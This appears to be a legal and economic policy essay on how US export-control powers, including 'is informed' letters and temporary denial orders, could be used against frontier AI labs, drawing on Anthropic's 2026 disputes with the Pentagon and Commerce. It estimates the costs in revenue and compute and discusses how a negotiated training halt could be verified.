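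On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the speech was a substantial motive for the government's response, and that the response would deter an ordinary person from speaking. The government can still win if it proves that it would have taken the same action regardless of the speech.

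The evidence of motive was unusually direct. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of delivering "a master class in arrogance", and in its only written analysis the Pentagon complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A senior Pentagon official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal days after supposedly identifying the company as a danger.

A lab could make the same claim about an export order that followed its criticism of the government. Anthropic would have some evidence for such a claim about the June letter. According to Rozenshtein, Hegseth celebrated the restriction as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government restricted only Anthropic even though other labs also offered models with advanced cyber capabilities.

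Commerce's defense would be considerably stronger than the Pentagon's. Commerce had Amazon's report of a way around the safeguards, which had nothing to do with Anthropic's opinions, and it lifted the restriction within three weeks. Lin distinguished an earlier case in which a federal appeals court found no retaliation because the government had a legitimate security reason for an order, despite hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points. On the public evidence, a retaliation claim over the June letter would be more likely to fail than succeed.

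Lin also found that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no meaningful notice and no chance to respond. She applied a doctrine called "stigma-plus", which protects a company when the government both damages its reputation and takes away something it has a legal right to. One precedent she cited involved a law that let officials publicly name people as excessive drinkers and bar others from selling them alcohol. A denial order works similarly, because BIS publishes the company's name and forbids others from supplying it with covered exports.

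Commerce would reply that exporting is a privilege that Congress can restrict. The government had a similar argument against Anthropic, which had no right to any particular federal contract, but Lin held that losing the right to be considered for contracts was enough to support its claim. A lab could make the same argument about a standard denial order, which takes away the right to apply for export licenses.

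Even when a company has this protection, the government can act first and hold a hearing later in a real emergency. Lin gave the example of a suspected terrorist group that might move its money if officials warned it before freezing its assets. A lab could copy weights abroad about as quickly, so BIS could justify acting without notice if it had evidence of a planned transfer. BIS would have much less excuse if its real concern was a training run lasting several months, because it would have plenty of time to show the lab the unclassified evidence and read its reply.

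The ruling has limited value as a precedent because one district judge's decision does not bind other courts. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that the government would probably fight it. A narrower case by Anthropic was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The facts were also exceptionally favorable to Anthropic. The Pentagon conceded that it had made procedural errors and that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other companies' AI models. BIS would have a far stronger case if it had shipping records or internal emails pointing to an illegal export.

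The case also concerned a procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, rather than ECRA. Anthropic won partly on APA claims, which a company usually can't bring against an export order.

### What a court can review

Under 50 U.S.C. 4821, most of the APA does not apply to Commerce's actions under ECRA. The exclusion covers the usual requirements for public rulemaking and the provisions that let courts set aside arbitrary decisions. A lab therefore could not win in court just by showing that BIS had ignored important evidence or explained its decision badly.

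The lab could still bring constitutional claims, such as retaliation or a denial of due process. It could also claim that Commerce acted beyond its legal powers ("ultra vires"), but courts make that very hard to prove. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on the Entity List. The federal appeals court in Washington held that ECRA barred its APA claim and that the company was unlikely to show the obvious overreach that an ultra vires claim requires.

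This standard helps Commerce in the dispute over hosted access. The better reading of the EAR is that ordinary use of a hosted model is not an export. But the statute does not expressly exclude it, and a judge might find Commerce's reading wrong without finding it plainly beyond the department's powers. A ban on domestic training would be much easier to challenge, because nothing crosses a border and no foreign person receives anything. Even so, Lin rejected Anthropic's ultra vires claim in the Pentagon case while ruling for the company on nearly everything else.

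A lab could also defy a letter and defend itself when the government tried to punish it. In a criminal case, prosecutors would have to prove that an export had happened, and a judge could not avoid the question. Few companies would choose this route, because their executives could go to prison if the defense failed.

### Legion's lawsuit and the companies that settle

The only known lawsuit against the June letter came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech. The San Jose, California, company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models. Some of its software developers are Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it sued the government in federal court in Washington, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

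Legion asked the court to cancel the restriction and planned to request an order blocking it during the case. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority and that the models and their answers were informational materials protected by sanctions law. ECRA gives the second argument some support, because it generally bars Commerce from controlling items that the sanctions statute protects. But the bar does not apply if the Secretary determines that certain controls are necessary, and Legion would still have had to persuade the court that an AI model counts as informational material.

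A customer like Legion could show a concrete injury, since its Canadian developers had lost a tool they used for work. But it knew less than Anthropic about the models and the government's concerns. It also could not easily have claimed that Commerce was retaliating against Anthropic for its speech.

Commerce withdrew the letter a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, July 7, 2026). The court never ruled on whether hosted access is an export. Courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and always ends too quickly to litigate. Legion might have tried that argument, but it had its models back and little reason to keep paying lawyers.

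When companies settle with BIS, the law stays as uncertain as it was. Applied Materials paid the maximum fine without asking a court whether its Korean machines counted as American. Anthropic made its promises about future models without conceding in public that Commerce could have compelled them. Each company had good reasons to settle, but Commerce can make the same legal claim against the next company, and other labs have to plan as if it might be valid.

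A lawsuit might not have taken much longer than the talks. Anthropic sued the Pentagon on March 9 and won a preliminary injunction 17 days later, on March 26, while the talks took 18 days to get the June letter withdrawn. The comparison somewhat overstates the case for suing, because Anthropic would not have had the APA claims against Commerce that it had against the Pentagon. Anthropic was also on better terms with Commerce, and when Legion sued, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly.

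## What a temporary denial order would do to a frontier AI lab

No frontier lab is known to have received a TDO, so any estimate of the effects must use a hypothetical case. The lab in this example is an independent American company with no other business to support it and no earlier export settlement. It earns $70 billion a year, half of it abroad, and BIS imposes a 180-day TDO on standard terms.

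Anthropic is the closest real company, and many of the figures below come from its stock market filings. Its run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, up $10 billion in a month, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of its 2025 sales, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

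| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $70 billion | Close to Anthropic's run rate in September 2026 |
| Foreign share of revenue | 50 percent | A guess, higher than Anthropic's share in 2025 |
| Length of the order | 180 days | The maximum before renewal |
| Share of compute abroad | 20 percent | A guess |
| Share of compute that serves customers | 50 percent, with the rest used for training | A guess |
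| Foreign persons among the staff | 30 percent | A guess |

### From a letter to a denial order

Training a model does not justify a TDO, so BIS would first need a rule that the lab might break. An "is informed" letter could create one. Suppose Commerce sends the lab a letter on March 1 requiring a license before it gives any foreign person its newest model or the model's weights. The lab closes accounts with foreign addresses but keeps serving American businesses, some of which have foreign employees. Its engineers also send an updated copy of the weights to a data center in London, wrongly believing that the letter covers only new customers.

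A former employee tells BIS about both on April 1. BIS's enforcement office asks for a TDO, arguing that the lab broke an explicit instruction within weeks and will probably do so again. The Assistant Secretary can sign the order that day without hearing from the lab.

The London transfer would be much better evidence than the American accounts, because it is clearly an export. If BIS relied only on the accounts, the lab could argue that it had not exported anything and that no export was imminent.

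Commerce cannot count on being able to follow a letter with a TDO, because a lab that obeyed the letter, as Anthropic did in June, would give BIS no breach to cite. This approach works best against a lab that breaches the letter through carelessness or defies it to get the question into court.

### What the order would forbid

The TDO would be far broader than the letter, because it would apply to every model the lab has and to software and technology that ordinarily need no license. How much of the lab's business it stopped would depend on what counts as an "export".

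On a narrow reading, "export" covers only what is sent abroad, including weights, software, chips, technical data, and any model answer that contains controlled technology. A broad reading also covers foreign persons' use of a hosted model and the release of technology to foreign persons inside the United States.

| Channel | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers | The lab may not send them weights or software, or serve them from weights it has exported. It may still answer them from American servers | The lab may not serve foreign persons anywhere, including in the United States |
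| Overseas compute | The lab may not run exported weights there, and nobody may ship it new chips | The ban also covers the use of chips that went abroad directly from a factory in Taiwan |
| Foreign employees | The lab may not send code, weights or other technology to staff abroad | Foreign persons in its American offices may not receive them either |
| Cloud partners and suppliers | They may not copy the lab's models to overseas servers or take a model in the United States knowing that it will go abroad | They may not sell foreign persons access to the models at all |
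| Investors and lenders | They may not finance exports to the lab or by it, such as new chips for its overseas data centers | They may not finance any part of its service to foreign persons |

The lab could ask BIS which reading it intended. BIS would have little reason to answer quickly, because a cautious company facing criminal penalties would probably follow the broad reading until it heard otherwise.

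### Foreign customers

Foreign customers account for a much larger share of Anthropic's consumer usage than of its revenue. The company said in September 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer usage came from outside the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). But subscriptions brought in only $789 million of its nearly $4.6 billion revenue that year, and most of the rest came from customers who paid by usage. Foreign customers accounted for just over a third of total sales.

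On a broad reading, the share at risk could be higher than that. An American bank might pay its bill in New York while its analysts in Mumbai do much of the work, and a subscriber in Ohio might be a foreign student. The assumed 50 percent allows for some of these users, but nobody outside the company can tell how many there are.

Losing a few large customers could also greatly reduce the lab's revenue. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can leave at any time. If the hypothetical lab had the same mix, its top five customers would each bring in an average of $3.5 billion a year. A multinational company that couldn't use the lab's models in its foreign offices might prefer a single supplier that could serve all its offices.

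Customers might not return after 180 days. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without frontier labs negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models, which they can run themselves, as a hedge. The Chinese model Kimi K3 is one option. In a joint British and American government test, it completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The test measured hacking rather than the office work most customers pay for, but it suggests that foreign buyers would still have a substitute, though a weaker one.

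### Overseas compute and the November 2026 rule

BIS (2026) described its rule of November 19, 2026 as a way to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so officials outside Commerce can strongly influence how BIS uses its powers.

Under the rule, suppliers of advanced chips need a license if they know that a data center will provide Chinese and other restricted companies with computing power above a set limit. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, first sold in 2022, would reach it. BIS adds together the computing power of data centers that operate as one system, even if they are in different places. If a data center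 refuses to provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever their customers are. Exporters do not need this license if the recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This is the exception that matters most to an American lab. The exporter has to file a report by the first business day of the month after each shipment. The report must list the parties and their parents, the destination, and the type, number and computing power of the chips, according to the National Law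 Review (2026).

The exception covers only the five countries newly added to the license requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and not the other 40 or so to which exporters already needed a license to send these chips. It also leaves the separate limit on Chinese use in place. If an American lab shared a Malaysian data center with a large Chinese tenant, the chip supplier could need a license because of that tenant.

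The exception would not protect a lab under a TDO. If BIS issued the TDO overnight, the exporter could ship to the lab's Malaysian site without a license on November 30 and commit a violation by making the same shipment on December 1. BIS would also know from the monthly reports who had supplied the lab's chips in those five countries, and could warn those suppliers first.

A temporary denial order might not cover the chips a lab already has overseas. The order's standard terms mainly cover items exported from the United States, but many AI chips go directly from Taiwan to a foreign data center. The lab could argue that it may keep using those chips, although BIS could point to the order's vague ban on "any other activity subject to the EAR". Even if the lab won, it would gain little, because the model weights it ran on those chips would normally have come from the United States, and it could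 not lawfully use those weights abroad.

Published figures rarely show how much of a lab's compute is overseas. Thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a report that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, through 2033 and 2034. Nscale is British, but a British company can own chips in Texas, so we can infer little about Anthropic's exposure to a TDO from the size of the deal. A lab that planned for a TDO would keep its training in the United States and use overseas sites to serve nearby customers.

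### Foreign employees

Under a TDO, an employee's location could matter more than their citizenship. On the narrow reading, the lab could not send its latest training code to an American engineer in its London office, because that would be an export. It could share the code with a British engineer in San Francisco, unless the original letter or another license requirement prevented it. On the broad reading, the lab could not share the code with either of them, but it could still share it with a British engineer in San Francisco who had a green card.

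Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi. At the assumed share of 30 percent, a lab that size would employ about 1,600 foreign persons. That number is uncertain, and it matters less than their roles. If the only people who know how to keep a very large training run stable are foreign persons, losing ten of them could do more damage than losing a thousand salespeople.

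The lab could begin sorting its employees by nationality on the first day, but it might still freeze everyone's access to its code for several days while it checked who could see what. It could then move the affected engineers to published research, which the regulations do not cover, or ask BIS to authorize them individually. BIS could approve those requests slowly, or approve them for safety work but refuse them for model training.

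Some of the damage would outlast the order. Engineers who could not do their jobs for six months could move to a rival that is free to show them its own models. They might not return even if BIS ended the TDO on day 180 and the lab regained its export privileges.

### Cloud partners and suppliers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own cloud services. Alba, Torrence and Day (2026) report in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* that these sales produced 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The TDO would also bind the cloud companies, which earn far more from their own exports than from any one lab. To protect that export business, they might stop selling the lab's models altogether, even though sales to Americans would remain legal.

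They also have strong reasons not to abandon the lab. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in the company. In November, seven chip and cloud companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of its stock, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*. OpenAI gives Microsoft a fifth of its revenue, according to ITWeb's *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question* (2026). A company with this much to lose would probably have its lawyers find out what it could still lawfully do for the lab, whereas the small manufacturers in North Carolina could not expect that from their customers.

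Some partners are less committed. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI, which makes the rival model Grok, about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Starting in 2027, that contract can be ended on 90 days' notice, half the length of a TDO. The hypothetical lab might lose a large American cluster that the order allowed it to use if it depended on a competitor in this way and the competitor could give notice.

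### Investors and lenders

A bank could still lend the lab money for American salaries and data centers, but it could not finance a shipment of chips to the lab's site in Norway. A general loan would be harder to judge, because the lab could spend some of it on something the order prohibits. The bank could require separate accounts, but setting them up would take time, and the lab might need the money quickly.

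The timing of the order would matter a great deal. Anthropic expected about $84.6 billion after fees from its November share sale and a related private placement, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A lab that received a TDO a week before such a sale would have to disclose the order and might have to postpone the sale or accept a lower price, but a week after the sale it would already have the money. Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion more on certain conditions, and investors with similar agreements might argue that a TDO had released them from their commitments.

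Shareholders could not easily force a founder-controlled lab to settle. Anthropic's seven co-founders were to hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters after the share sale. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The people deciding whether to halt training could therefore ignore a falling share price for some time, but a lender demanding repayment would be harder to ignore.

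### The cost in revenue and cash

The lab's lost revenue is R × (f + s(1 − f)) × days/365, where R is annual revenue, f is the share of it from foreign sales, and s is the share of domestic sales the lab loses. The formula assumes that the lab loses all its foreign sales, which would happen only if the broad reading applies or the lab is too cautious to rely on the narrow one.

If the hypothetical lab kept all its domestic sales, it would lose $70 billion × 0.5 × 180/365, or about $17 billion. If it also lost every domestic sale, the total would be about $35 billion. The middle case below assumes that cloud partners account for 48 percent of domestic sales and stop all of those sales.

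| Domestic sales lost | The hypothetical lab | A lab with Anthropic's revenue of $81 billion and a foreign share of one-third |
|---|---|---|
| None | $17.3 billion | $13.3 billion |
| 48 percent | $25.5 billion | $26.1 billion |
| All | $34.5 billion | $39.9 billion |

The lower figures are more realistic for a well-prepared lab. It might cut off all customers at first, as Anthropic did with two models in June, but it would have a strong incentive to restore access for verified American customers. If the hypothetical lab did this after two weeks and lost only foreign sales from then on, it would lose $18.6 billion.

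Even that is a large sum compared with past spending on training. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in all of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, and that probably includes the cost of serving customers. But labs' computing bills have grown so quickly that the comparison is out of date. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, due in the year to September 2027. If those payments were spread evenly, about $35 billion would be due in 180 days, roughly what the hypothetical lab would lose by shutting down completely.

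A lab would have to cover most of the lost revenue from its savings. Anthropic was close to breaking even in the third quarter, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It would not have to pay cloud partners their fees (about 16 cents per dollar in 2025) on lost sales, but it would still owe the minimum payments for compute.

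Anthropic could have afforded this. It had about $132 billion in cash and investments at the end of June, almost four times the loss from a complete 180-day shutdown. That would also have covered the $70.7 billion bill for about 22 months with no revenue, not counting salaries and other costs. A lab with $20 billion in savings could survive the loss of its foreign sales for one term but would be in serious trouble if BIS renewed the order.

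### Would training stop?

The TDO would probably not force a well-funded lab to stop training, and could leave it with more compute for training. Before the order, the hypothetical lab uses half its compute to train models and half to serve customers. The order then cuts off the 20 percent of its compute that is abroad. How much of the rest the lab can use for training depends on how many customers it still has to serve.

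| Situation | Share of the lab's original compute left for training |
|---|---|
| Before the order | 50 percent |
| It keeps all its customers and serves them from the United States | 30 percent |
| It loses its foreign customers, who made up half of use | 55 percent |
| It loses all its customers | 80 percent |

The narrow reading could therefore slow training more than the broad one. If the lab may still serve foreign customers from Virginia, it has to do so with fewer chips, and it might take more chips from training to protect its revenue. If it may not serve those customers at all, the American chips they were using become free. The lab gains compute for training if it no longer needs more serving capacity than it loses abroad, which under these assumptions happens once it loses more than 40 percent of customer use.

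The lab would have a financial reason to train on the spare chips. Contracts like Anthropic's require payment whether or not the lab uses the capacity, so leaving the chips idle would save very little. But some of the capacity would be unsuitable for a large training run, which needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. A lab can serve customers from smaller groups of chips in many places, and it could still use those groups for experiments or to generate training data.

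Losing staff, partners or financing could still force the lab to pause a training run. On the broad reading, the lab might lose the foreign engineers who run its main training system and need weeks or months to replace them. A cloud company might end a contract for a large American cluster. Lenders might demand repayment when the lab could not sell shares. A lab with little cash that suffered two of these losses at once might not restart the run for a long time.

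If the lab was training a model in Norway, the order would stop the run directly. The lab might then start again on American chips, but it would lose the time and money it had already spent.

### A lab inside Google or Meta

BIS would have a harder choice if the lab belonged to Google or Meta. If it limited the order to the AI division, the parent could keep paying for training out of its advertising revenue. Lost sales, nervous lenders or a canceled share sale would then put little pressure on the lab.

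BIS could instead name the parent company, or add it as a related person. If the parent earned $400 billion a year, half of it abroad, an order that stopped all its foreign sales would cost it about $99 billion over 180 days. Its managers might well halt a training run to avoid that, since the run would be worth only a small fraction of those sales. But the order would threaten phones, email and cloud services around the world over a dispute about one product, so the parent might reasonably doubt that the government would issue it.

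An order against Google could also affect its competitors. Anthropic rents computing power from Google and sells its models through Google's cloud, so it could lose foreign sales. Google's AI lab is headquartered in London, and its researchers there would lose access to new code from California under either reading of "export".

A TDO would most threaten an independent lab with little cash, which may not be the lab whose training most worries the government.

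### What a halt would have to be worth

A lab would agree to stop training only if the halt cost it less than the order. The cost of a halt depends mostly on how much new models contribute to growth. Suppose the lab's run-rate revenue would rise by $10 billion a month with continued training, as Anthropic's did in October, and would stay flat without it. A six-month halt would then cost about $15 billion in sales, and by the end the lab would be earning about $5 billion a month less than if it had kept training.

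On those numbers, the halt would be a poor bargain. The lab would recover about $17 billion in foreign sales but give up $15 billion in growth, leaving it about $2 billion ahead. It would lose that advantage within about two weeks of the halt's end, because it would still be selling older models. The assumption probably overstates the cost of a halt, since a lab can win new customers with the models it has. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also reports that Anthropic had been growing more slowly before October. But a lab that refused to halt could hope to end the order by fixing its export controls, which would be much cheaper.

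The government would have more leverage if it could credibly threaten repeated renewals, since each one would cost the lab another $17 billion. But the lab's refusal to halt training would not justify a renewal, and BIS would have little else to cite once the lab had recalled its weights from London and locked its export systems.

Commerce would therefore have to make the halt part of a settlement over the original breach. It could offer a smaller fine and a suspended denial order in return for a promise not to train models above a certain size for six months. The suspended order would have to list training such a model as a ground for activation. A lab facing an enormous fine for selling to millions of foreign users might accept, especially if it was short of cash.

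The promise would need careful drafting. A ban on all training would have stopped Anthropic from building the new classifier that helped end the June restriction. A limit based only on the computing power used in one training run would let the lab divide the work among several runs or keep improving a model it had already finished. The lab would also want a fixed end date and a written commitment that Commerce would not immediately send another letter for the same reason.

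### Checking that a lab has stopped

BIS's usual methods would not show whether the lab was keeping its promise. Inspectors investigating an export can look for shipping records, but a lab can train a model in one building without creating any. The monthly reports under the November rule cover chips sent to five foreign countries, so they would not list chips in Virginia.

Electricity use is also a poor test of whether a lab is training models, because chips use a lot of power when serving customers too. Inspectors would need records of which jobs ran on which chips, how long they ran and what files they produced. They could compare these with the cloud companies' own records. Anthropic rents from at least six companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda), so inspectors who checked only one or two could miss an entire training run.

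BIS might lack the power to demand all of this for work that involves no export, but the lab could agree to it in a settlement, as ZTE agreed to outside monitors. According to thezvi, Anthropic already plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and evaluators with access to its training systems could do much of the checking. They would probably catch a large run that continued for weeks. They would have more trouble proving that a smaller job was a safety experiment and not preparation for the next model.

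### If rivals keep training

A halt would cost one lab much more if its competitors carried on, because they could sell newer models to its customers and hire its researchers. The halted lab would also be paying for idle chips, so it might try to rent them to another lab to recover some of the cost. The chips would then go on training a frontier model in the same American data center, but for a different company.

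A temporary denial order could strongly affect even a lab that supports slowing down, such as Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly. But according to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will not slow down alone, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI. A government would be more likely to get Anthropic's agreement if it could offer every major lab the same terms.

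Commerce could send every lab the same letter on the same day, but it couldn't follow up with a TDO against each of them, because it would need evidence that each one was about to violate export law. Labs that obeyed the letter would provide no such evidence. They could keep training in the US and would have a good chance of taking customers from the labs under a TDO.
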